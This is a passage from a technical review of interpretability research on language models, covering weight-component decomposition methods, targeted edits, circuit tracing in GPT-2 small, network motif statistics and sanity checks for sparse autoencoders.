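The same query component takes part in a second behaviour when it pairs with a different key component, one that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This key component is important on 16% of tokens. The pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary between heads.

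A third case shows why a component can be active without being important. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its two main partners are key components, one for "it" and another mainly for "there" and "here". In "she is", the query component responds strongly to "is", but neither partner is present, so removing the query component changes little and its importance is usually zero. In "there is", a partner is present and the query component becomes important. The mechanism is crude enough that a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

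### Changing what a component writes

If a component reads one thing and writes another, we should be able to change what it writes without changing what it reads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this on emoticons. The researchers found six components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They tried to change what one of these components writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

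They left the read direction v alone and replaced the write direction u with the model's output direction for the token "o":

W′ = W − (u + αd)vᵀ.

Here d is the output direction scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. Because v·x is negative on emoticons, the minus sign cancels it and the probability of "o" rises.

The edit worked, but ordinary training worked better when it had enough examples. The researchers trained a low-rank change to the same matrix to make the model predict "o", as the edit had, while leaving its predictions on nearby text unchanged. With 10 examples, training caused fewer side effects than the hand edit in the 20 tokens on either side, but more across the whole data set. With 947 examples, it caused fewer side effects both nearby and across the whole data set.

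The researchers call the test preliminary and say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have components devoted to them. The hand edit was the first technique they tried, and it did not account for the layer between the edited matrix and the output. The edit's main advantage is that it needs no labelled training examples once someone has found the component.

### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

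Work on language models began before VPD. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. SPD's original importance networks processed each token separately, so Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to incorporate information from other tokens.

They first decomposed a two-layer toy model trained to find an earlier marker token and copy the token after it. The model was expected to first store, at the copied token's position, the information that this token follows the marker, and then use that information to locate the token from the final position. SPD found one component in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix, but 11 in the second value matrix, probably because that matrix has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens, which takes more than one dimension.

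Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most components are unused, and SPD could use them to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the matrices at a time, as VPD also does, so that the components also had to work alongside the original weights.

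The decomposition had 96 active components in total. In the first neuron layer, two were active only for Kobe Bryant, one on part of his first name and one on his surname, and another was active only for "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights greatly lowered the probability of the correct sport and had much less effect on other facts. For Bryant, suppressing both directions had the largest effect, perhaps because "Kobe" suggests basketball by itself. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

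Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts. Their edits are only moderate evidence for this because, as they mention, earlier research found that editing part of a model can change a fact even if the fact isn't stored there. They also didn't test the components under adversarial masks. VPD's developers describe the study as covering a single layer of GPT-2 small.

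### Decomposing only what a task needs

Two sentences produce activations in only a few directions. The components have to be correct along those directions, but their values in other directions don't affect the loss. Deleting such a component may therefore do unpredictable damage on other text.

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, proposed a way to prevent this. They train on two streams of text at once, the target text they want to explain and ordinary text:

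- On target text, the method works like VPD and can't rely on the remainder Δ.
- On ordinary text, Δ always stays in place, so it can handle everything that the target text never uses.
- Components add to the importance loss on both kinds of text, but Δ is free. Training therefore moves any mechanism that the target doesn't need into Δ and discourages the other components from interfering with ordinary text.

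Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs to a toy network with 100 known mechanisms and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process those inputs. Training the targeted decomposition took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

They then returned to the four-layer model and targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 components. A model made from only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model often defaulted to one token, such as "the" in English.

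Many of the 1,638 components are also used for other kinds of text, so deleting them all would harm the model's performance on more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for components that were often active on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual components like these made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages almost unchanged.

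### Removing and swapping memorised sequences

The most precise edits were in a 12-layer model with about the same number of parameters as GPT-2 small. The model had memorised "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", two lines that programmers nearly always write the same way. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted only these two prompts and found 248 components. Some mattered for only one prompt and others for both.

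Deleting the components specific to one prompt removed that prompt's completion and changed the predictions on other text by a divergence of less than 0.01. As a control, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on the two prompts without any ordinary text. The resulting components reproduced the completions correctly, but deleting any of them heavily damaged predictions on other text. Reconstructing the target well therefore doesn't show that a component is safe to remove.

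Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write directions of two pairs of components, rescaling them to account for how strongly each component responds. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including within longer code. Most other predictions barely changed, even where the model expected "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This is stronger evidence than deletion because training never rewarded components for working after a swap. They say they tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select successes from a larger set of attempts.

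Targeted components can be coarser than those from a full decomposition. In the four-layer model, targeting the two import prompts gave 77 components, while the same prompts used 1,708 components of the full decomposition. If two mechanisms always respond together and in the same proportion on the target text, the method can merge them into one component. Separating them requires including text on which they respond differently.

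Duplicate mechanisms are a bigger risk for anyone trying to erase knowledge, because training may keep one copy and move the other into Δ. To look for such cases, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed components one at a time, from the full model and from the isolated circuit. If a removal hurts the circuit but hardly affects the full model, the full model probably contains a duplicate. In a toy model they trained to copy tokens in two separate layers, the decomposition missed many duplicates. It seemed to miss some in the CSS model too, but none in the import example. The test applies to only a small fraction of components, so it can't rule out other missed duplicates.

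### Activation-supported decomposition

All these models are small. *Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, argues that VPD fails on larger ones and proposes an alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). VPD learns about a matrix mainly from changes in the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away. ASPD instead uses the matrix's own output and the nearby activations.

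A sparse autoencoder finds features in the residual stream r near the matrix W. Each feature has its own weight component, with a gate g that is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. For an input x, the method approximates the matrix's output as

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + ….

Training minimises two errors together:

‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²,

where r̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of r. The first term makes the components imitate W, and the second ties each one to a feature of the activations. A transcoder is nearly a special case. If we drop the second term and let the gate open whenever v·x is positive, each part of the sum becomes ReLU(v·x)u. ASPD allows the direction that opens the gate to differ from the direction that the component reads.

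ASPD requires only that the components with open gates give the right output. Unlike VPD, it doesn't require its components to add up to W or to be removable in any combination.

The researchers compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models: a neuron layer's input matrix in GPT-2 small, a neuron layer's output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens. In their version of the intruder test, the judge saw four passages on which a component was active and one from another component. They tested 200 components for each method:

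| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, counting only importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were nearly unreadable by this measure. They were also more repetitive than ASPD's. In Gemma, the average overlap between the tokens that activated two different components was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD.

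The researchers also tested editing. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its features, and deleted the weight components that affected it most. They then measured the share of the total change in feature activity that fell on the chosen feature. In Qwen, the share with ASPD was 6.7 times the share with random deletions, while with VPD it was 0.9 times. But even with ASPD, only about 5% of the change fell on the chosen feature. In Gemma, the ratio to random deletions was 4.3 for transcoders and 2.7 for ASPD.

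### How serious is the challenge to VPD?

The comparison is evidence that VPD may not scale well, but it isn't decisive. VPD needs careful tuning, and ASPD's developers ran it themselves. They used the same loss coefficients on all three models, although VPD's developers recommend adjusting several of them for each decomposition. They found that the importance loss was often too weak or too strong, so they also tried a version that adjusted its strength automatically, but the results on the larger models remained poor. This makes a badly chosen coefficient for the importance loss a less likely explanation, though the other coefficients could still be a problem.

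Decomposing one matrix at a time may also put VPD at a disadvantage. A large model can often compensate for changes to a single matrix, so removing components from it may barely affect the final predictions. VPD would then have little information about which components matter. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction error to VPD, which tests part of this idea, raised the intruder scores only slightly, to 0.25 in Gemma and 0.24 in Qwen. Counting only importance above 0.1 raised them further, to 0.38 and 0.34, still well below ASPD's scores.

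The measures also favour ASPD, because they give higher scores to components that correspond to readable features. None of them tests whether components add up to the weights or hold up under adversarial masks, the properties VPD was designed to have. The editing test subtracts uvᵀ from W, which changes the output wherever v·x isn't zero, including on tokens where ASPD's gate is closed. ASPD does nothing in training to keep such changes harmless.

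Readability of components and robustness to removal may conflict. When the researchers added a random-removal loss to the transcoder, its intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 in Qwen. They still think this loss provides important properties, including protection against feature splitting, but they left it out of ASPD. In the four-layer model, VPD achieved both readable components and some robustness to removal, so the goals are compatible in principle. It is not yet known whether a method can achieve both in a model the size of Qwen-3-8B.

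## Joining components into circuits and counting repeated wiring patterns

A weight component belongs to a single matrix, but most mechanisms involve several matrices. To explain a mechanism, we have to work out which components act together and which components pass information to others. This gives a graph with components as nodes and their interactions as edges. Researchers can then search such graphs for recurring wiring patterns, called motifs.

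### Grouping components that the same inputs need

One way to join VPD's components is to group those that are important at the same token positions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* chooses the groups by description length. The researchers first round each importance to 1 if it is above 0.01 and to 0 otherwise. A group counts as active wherever at least one of its members is. If there are k groups, and group i is active at sᵢ positions and contains rᵢ components, the cost of the grouping is the sum over all groups of

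sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ).

Picking one group out of k takes log₂k bits, so the first term is the number of bits needed to list the active groups at every position. The second term grows with the number of components someone has to examine at each position, and α sets the weight of this term. Merging two groups shortens the lists but adds components to positions that don't need them.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so log₂k is 10, and two single components are each important at 100 positions. If they share 80 of these positions, they cost 200 × (10 + α) apart and about 120 × (10 + 2α) merged, so merging is cheaper when α is below 20. If they share only 20 positions, α has to be below 1.25. In general, if two components are equally common and the second is important at a share c of the first one's positions, merging reduces the cost when

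α < ½ log₂k × c/(1 − c).

The algorithm starts with every component in its own group and merges one pair at a time until a single group is left. It then returns to the point where merging stopped reducing the cost. To choose each merge, the algorithm ranks the possible merges by cost and picks one at random, strongly favouring the few with the lowest cost, because always taking the lowest could lead to a poor result later.

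The resulting groups can span several layers. One group contains components from the value matrices of the second and third layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. But the method compares importances only at the same position, so it may never group the query and key components of an induction head, because the query component acts at the current token and the key component at an earlier one. It can also group components that are needed on the same tokens for unrelated reasons.

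Another problem is that the grouping comes after training. If two components cancel each other out, VPD counts both as important. If they were in one group from the start, VPD would only remove them together, and neither would be needed. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found most single components easy enough to interpret.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by what they do rather than where they are active. It uses ordinary neurons, but the method could also work with other components. For each neuron, it estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. It then computes the cosine similarity between two neurons on each measure, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Similarities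 of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5, so two neurons must match on both measures to score highly.

The researchers choose the number of groups, and a standard clustering method then divides the neurons among them. With 16 groups on questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a simpler method. However, the groups were not clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are distinct, was only 0.07.

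### Scoring the connection between two components

Grouping doesn't show which component passes information to which. For that, *Weights Read and Write Features* defines an interaction score between an earlier component u₁v₁ᵀ and a later one u₂v₂ᵀ:

score = (average of g₂g₁(v₁·x)) × (u₁·v₂).

Here x is the input to the earlier matrix, and g₁ and g₂ are the components' gates, each 1 or 0. The first factor measures how strongly the earlier component writes while the later one is active, averaged over all positions. The second measures how well the earlier component's write direction matches the later one's read direction.

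For example, suppose that in 1,000 positions the earlier component is active at 100, with v₁·x = 2 each time, and the later one is active at 50 of those. The first factor is 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.1. If u₁·v₂ is 0.8, the score is 0.08.

The second factor alone is the virtual weight discussed earlier, which can be large between features that never occur together. The interaction score is zero for such features, which removes one kind of interference. But positive and negative contributions can cancel in the average. If v₁·x is 2 at half of the shared positions and −2 at the other half, the score is zero even though the connection is active at every one. A high score also doesn't show that the later component depends on the signal, which may be small compared with the rest of that component's input. The paper therefore uses the score to rank candidate connections. Attention scores need a separate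 formula for each head, because query and key components don't form a sequence.

VPD's developers measure connections on one prompt at a time. They take the gradient of the later component's activation with respect to the earlier one's, then multiply it by the earlier component's activation and importance. They block the gradient from passing through any other component, so the result includes only the direct effect. This accounts for non-linear steps, but like any gradient it describes only the effect of small changes. The resulting graph shows how strongly one component influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

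### How the model chooses "her"

The model uses hundreds of VPD's components even on a short prompt. To study a single prediction, the researchers keep the components fixed and learn new importances for that prompt. Training reduces the importances as far as possible while keeping the chosen token likely under both random and adversarial masks.

One prompt was "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 components, and its strongest connections form two routes:

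- Components in the first neuron layer respond to "princess". Attention in the fourth layer copies this information to the next position, where an output component raises the probability of "her".
- Components in the first and third neuron layers recognise "lost" as a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

Removing the first route's output component from the original model changed the model's top prediction to "his". This is good evidence that the component carries information about gender, although another component on the same route also responds to scientific text. The evidence for the verb route is weaker because it consists of attributions and the kinds of text that activate its components.

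The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown." Of the 150 components in the first graph, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the second, including those on the verb route. The components carrying gender information were different, and those for "prince" were active in both male and female contexts. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless it detects a female subject, which fits the result of the removal.

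They also built smaller graphs by testing only masks equal to the importances g. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun when the model runs with each graph's components. The original probabilities were 0.586 for "her" and 0.512 for "his".

| Graph | Components | Masks equal to g | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", built with adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
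| "his", built with adversarial masks | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |
| "her", built with masks equal to g | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six components match the main parts of the two routes almost exactly, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They are not the whole mechanism, because the small graph leaves out components that favour other words and so makes "her" more likely than the original model does. An adversarial search of only four steps made the prediction fail. The 150-component graph is also incomplete, since the same kind of search lowers the probability it gives "her" to below the original model's. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 components.

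### How the model closes a bracket

The second case was the prompt "< u , v >". The original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v", and the graph for this prediction has 158 components. Here the researchers removed more parts from the original model:

| Parts removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Either of the two neuron-layer components with the strongest direct effect | 0.158 or 0.243 |
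| Both of these components | 0.046 |
| The graph's attention output components in the second layer | 0.015 |
| The graph's attention output components in the third layer | 0.02 |
| The graph's attention output components in the fourth layer, except one | 0.498 |

Without the two neuron-layer components, or without the third layer's attention output, the model still predicted some kind of closing symbol. These parts therefore seem to identify which bracket is open. Without the second layer's attention output, the model's top prediction was the end of the text.

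The attributions suggest that attention in the second layer brings information about the bracket to "v", which then makes the third layer look for an opening bracket. The removals show that both layers matter, but not that the second triggers the third.

The damage caused by removing a component can be misleading about what the component does. Removing the one component left in place in the fourth layer destroys the prediction, but that component affects many later ones, and the researchers think it mainly sets the typical size of activations.

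This case also shows why the choice of masks matters. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention output components from the graph, the probability of ">" fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed near 1.000 with masks equal to g. Someone who used only masks equal to g would conclude that these components are unnecessary, although removing them from the original model reduces the probability to 0.015.

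### The indirect object circuit in weight components

ASPD has produced a circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 small. The researchers decomposed all 72 of the model's attention and neuron-layer matrices together, using 6,144 components per matrix, or 442,368 in total. The components' read and write directions contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices themselves. On average, 32 components per matrix are active on each token.

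They studied the indirect object task with the prompt about Mary and John, and confirmed two parts of the known circuit by editing weights:

- In induction head 5.5, one query component is active on names and one key component on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern.
- In inhibition head 8.6, removing another pair of query and key components greatly reduced its attention to the expected position.

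The connections between heads have weaker support. Output components of duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 are among the strongest contributors to two value components in head 8.6, which supplies information to the queries of the mover heads. The evidence consists of interaction scores, gradient-based estimates of each component's effect, and tests of which text activates the components. For example, the two value components respond more strongly to repeated names.

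ASPD therefore recovers much of a known circuit in terms of weights, but the analysis used a single prompt, and recovering a known circuit is easier than discovering an unknown one. The channel swaps by Merullo and colleagues are stronger evidence for the connection from head 8.6 to a mover head. Some ASPD components are also broader than the circuit requires. For example, the key component in head 5.5 represents a token that follows any name, whereas the task needs the token after "John".

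The same method can trace a connection within a neuron layer. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an input component active on NBC, ABC and Fox interacts most strongly with an output component active in news contexts generally. This looks like a step from particular organisations to a broader topic, but the evidence is again mostly interaction scores.

### Counting motifs

These circuits describe individual behaviours. Motif counting instead looks for patterns across a whole network or graph. It has four steps:

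1. Choose a threshold and keep only the connections stronger than it.
2. Count every pattern of three or four connected nodes.
3. Generate many random networks that share certain properties with the real one, and count the same patterns in them.
4. Calculate z = (count in the real network − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts.

If all connections lead from earlier to later layers, three connected nodes can form only four patterns: a chain, two nodes connecting to one, one node connecting to two, and the feedforward loop. Four connected nodes can form 24 patterns.

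Nearly every pair of components interacts to some degree, so the count depends on the threshold for treating an interaction as a connection. The largest weights aren't always the most important, so the count is worth repeating at several thresholds. A threshold on absolute size also treats positive and negative connections alike, even though a feedforward loop whose two routes reinforce each other does something different from one whose routes cancel.

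Suppose a random network has three layers of ten nodes, and each possible forward connection, including those that skip the middle layer, is independently present with probability 0.1. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to choose one node per layer, and each choice forms a feedforward loop with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the expected number of loops is 1. The standard deviation is about 1.11, slightly higher than if the loops were independent, because loops can share connections. If the real network has 12 loops, its z-score is (12 − 1)/1.11 ≈ 9.9.

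The random networks, together called the null model, define what counts as chance. If the real network has twice as many connections, the probability should be 0.2. Random networks then have 8 loops on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so the same 12 loops give a z-score of only 1.0.

Giving the random networks the same number of connections isn't always enough. Suppose one middle node receives a connection from every node in the first layer and sends one to every node in the third, while the other middle nodes have no connections. Ten more connections go directly from the first layer to the third. Each direct connection forms a loop with the two connections that link the same nodes through that middle node, so there are ten loops. One tenth of the possible connections are present, as in the first example, and z is about 8. But if each node in the random networks keeps its original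 numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, as in the null model of Milo and colleagues, every random network also has exactly ten loops, so the apparent motif is a consequence of having one very well-connected node.

A small relative excess can give a large z-score when the expected count is high. With an average of 100 patterns and a standard deviation of 10, a 10% excess gives z = 1. With an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the same percentage excess gives z = 10. It is therefore better to report the counts as well as the z-score.

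### Motifs in trained networks

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) asked whether motifs can form in a network that starts with each neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer. Their network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and 4 outputs. It learned to classify examples from two synthetic data sets, one with a hierarchical structure like a family tree and one with separate clusters of related variables. They tried three ways of choosing the starting weights and compared the motifs before and after training.

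The four-node results were similar for all three starting schemes, and the same two patterns stood out most. Zambra and colleagues conclude that learning mainly determines the final wiring but that the starting weights can strongly bias it. Networks started with two of the schemes had more pronounced motifs before training and also learned faster. The researchers suggest that the early motifs may help learning, but this is only a correlation, because the schemes also differ in other ways that affect training speed. The network was tiny, and the tasks were easy enough for it to reach perfect accuracy within a few passes through the data.

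In a larger study, *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) trained 350 networks, each from different random starting weights, to calculate the forces that a simulated hawkmoth needs for controlled flight. Each network had 10 inputs, hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 neurons, and 7 outputs. The researchers then pruned the networks, alternately removing the smallest weights and retraining, until 98% of the weights were gone. They compared each pruned network with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of neurons and connections in every layer.

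All 350 networks gave similar results. Chains were much rarer than in the random networks, and all the other patterns counted were much more common. The average z-scores had magnitudes of around 10 or more at the highest level of pruning. In networks with few connections removed, the scores were close to zero, because the connections can be arranged in few ways when nearly all are present.

Zahn and colleagues interpret this as networks converging on similar wiring despite different starting weights. But their null model doesn't preserve each neuron's number of connections, which alone determines several of the counts. A neuron with n connections to the next layer contributes n(n − 1)/2 pairs of connections that share a starting point. Ten neurons with two connections each contribute 10 pairs in total, whereas one neuron with 20 contributes 190. The numbers of connections entering and leaving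 each neuron likewise determine the number of two-step chains.

A null model that preserved these numbers would show no excess of either pattern. For these patterns, the results therefore show only that pruning distributes connections unevenly among neurons. This may be a repeatable effect of training, but it isn't evidence of a preferred wiring pattern. Patterns with more neurons could still be more common than a stricter null model predicts, but the study did not test this. It also used only one task, so it can't show whether the similarity comes from the task or from the pruning method.

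### Patterns that could never occur

A null model can also fail by allowing connections that the real network can't have. An unreviewed online post about 99 attribution graphs, which its forum's automated screening rejected, reports z-scores near −15 for patterns with two-way connections. In these graphs, influence passes only from earlier to later parts of the model, so two-way connections are impossible. The post describes a null model with the same restriction, but then every random network would also contain none of these patterns, the standard deviation would be zero, and the z-score would be undefined. A score near −15 requires random networks with many two-way connections, so the post can't have used the null model it describes.

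This kind of error can also make other patterns look common. Three nodes with a connection between each pair form either a feedforward loop or a cycle. Six of the eight ways to direct the connections produce a feedforward loop, and two produce a cycle. If all connections lead forward, every such triangle is a feedforward loop. For 1,000 separate triangles, random directions would give an average of 750 feedforward loops with a standard deviation of about 14. A network whose connections all lead forward has 1,000 feedforward loops, so the z-score is about 18 even if nothing else about its wiring is unusual.

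A feedforward loop needs a connection that skips a layer, so it can't occur in networks where each layer connects only to the next, like those of Zambra and colleagues and Zahn and colleagues. Comparing these networks with random ones that allow layer-skipping connections would make the loop look strongly underrepresented. Transformers can contain feedforward loops because a later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream.

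Neither of these studies counted patterns among learned weight components. Such a count would need a null model that keeps the order of the layers, the types of connection the architecture allows, and each component's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The count would also depend on how the researchers built the graph. The six-component graph for "her" consists of two separate routes, whereas the 150-component graph for the same prediction has many more connections that could form loops.

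## Testing whether components are real and whether they recur

Motif counts need to be compared with counts from random networks, and components need controls too, because every decomposition method returns components whether or not the network contains the kind of part it is designed to find. Researchers can plant known features and check whether the method recovers them, run it on an untrained network, and repeat it from a different random start. They can also remove the components and measure the effect on inputs they didn't use to find them.

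### Planted features

The toy networks used to test APD and SPD had at most a few times as many features as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. They built each activation vector by summing about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active per vector.

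When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which most researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction.

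Real features vary greatly in frequency, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them very common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity here, so a dictionary can reconstruct most activations fairly well while missing nearly every rare feature.

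These data fitted the superposition hypothesis exactly, so the failures are a serious concern for real networks, where the hypothesis may hold only roughly. Passing such a test is less conclusive than failing it, because features in a real network may be correlated in ways that the planted features are not.

### Random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies that had random weights and with the same models before training. As a further control, they fed the trained models a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

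A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activated it. It then judged, using only the explanation, whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks scored about equally, while the control with random token vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

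A likely reason is that a random network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs. Its activations therefore contain a trace of that word, and an autoencoder can find a feature for it even though the network has learned nothing. To check how simple the features were, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models.

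Training changes the features, but the usual interpretability score can't detect the change. A researcher who reports that 80% of components are readable should also report the percentage for a random network. This control can also support a method. For example, Millidge and Black found no readable word lists when they applied SVD to random matrices.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one baseline they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another the encoder directions. In a third, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. At least 64% of its squared length (0.8²) therefore still lay along a direction chosen before training. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on four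 common measures:

| Measure | Ordinary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising, because researchers often treat successful editing as evidence that a feature is real. With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, some combination of nearly random directions may be good enough for an edit. High scores on these measures are poor evidence that the ordinary features are right, though these results don't prove them wrong.

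### Comparing components

Repeating a decomposition is only useful if we can tell whether two sets of components agree. They agree on a component if the same direction appears in both, ignoring sign and scale. They agree on a subspace if groups of components span the same space, even if no single direction matches. They agree on a function if the components do the same job, even if their directions are entirely different.

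In the running example, the pairs {a, b} and {a+b, a−b} span the same plane and rebuild the same matrix, but they share no components. The cosine similarity between a and a+b is only 0.71.

For rank-one components, the similarity of the whole matrices is the product of two cosines:

cos(u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂).

The overall similarity of two components is the product of the cosine similarities of their read and write directions, so if each is 0.7, the overall similarity is only 0.49. Multiplying the cosines also removes the sign ambiguity, because reversing both u and v leaves the product unchanged.

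The simplest way to compare two sets of components is to match each component in one set with the most similar component in the other and average the similarities, but this allows several components to have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ have similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 with B₁, and 0.8 and 0.1 with B₂. Both are most similar to B₁, so the simple method gives an average of 0.875. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for an average of 0.825.

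Subspaces can be compared by the principal angles between them. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of these angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace. The sets {a, b} and {a+b, a−b} span the same plane, so both cosines are 1.

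Each measure has its own chance level. In the table, d is the number of dimensions, and the directions are random and evenly spread.

| Measure | Chance level |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of two directions | Average 0, standard deviation 1/√d |
| Highest cosine similarity among m candidates | At most about √(2 ln m / d) |
| Average squared cosine between two k-dimensional subspaces | k/d |
| Jaccard overlap (shared parts divided by all parts in either set) when each set contains a share p of the network | About p/(2 − p) |

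Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, but the best match among 1,600 random candidates reaches about 0.12. Large subspaces overlap even more. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of the same space have an average squared cosine of 0.17, and two random planes in three dimensions always share a line.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a similar baseline to compare what attention heads read. It takes the matrix WᵀW for each head and calculates the cosine similarity between these matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. For random heads the expected value is about

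k/(d + k + 1) = 128/(768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.143.

A similarity of 0.14 would therefore be no evidence that two heads read the same information. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, which raises the overlap expected by chance, so random directions with the same covariance as the activations, or the components before training, are better baselines than evenly spread directions.

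When two networks don't share coordinates, their components can't be compared directly. A researcher can instead run both networks on the same inputs and correlate their components' activity. But components that detect different things can also correlate, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would.

### Do repeated runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on a neuron layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the two differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matchings of the encoder directions and of the decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

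Only 42% of the features were shared. The matches are clearly real, since a cosine of 0.7 in 768 dimensions is about 19 standard deviations above chance. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more autoencoders increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

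Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with the feature it was paired with in the other run was 0.10. One run can therefore miss interpretable features that appear in another, although features that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average.

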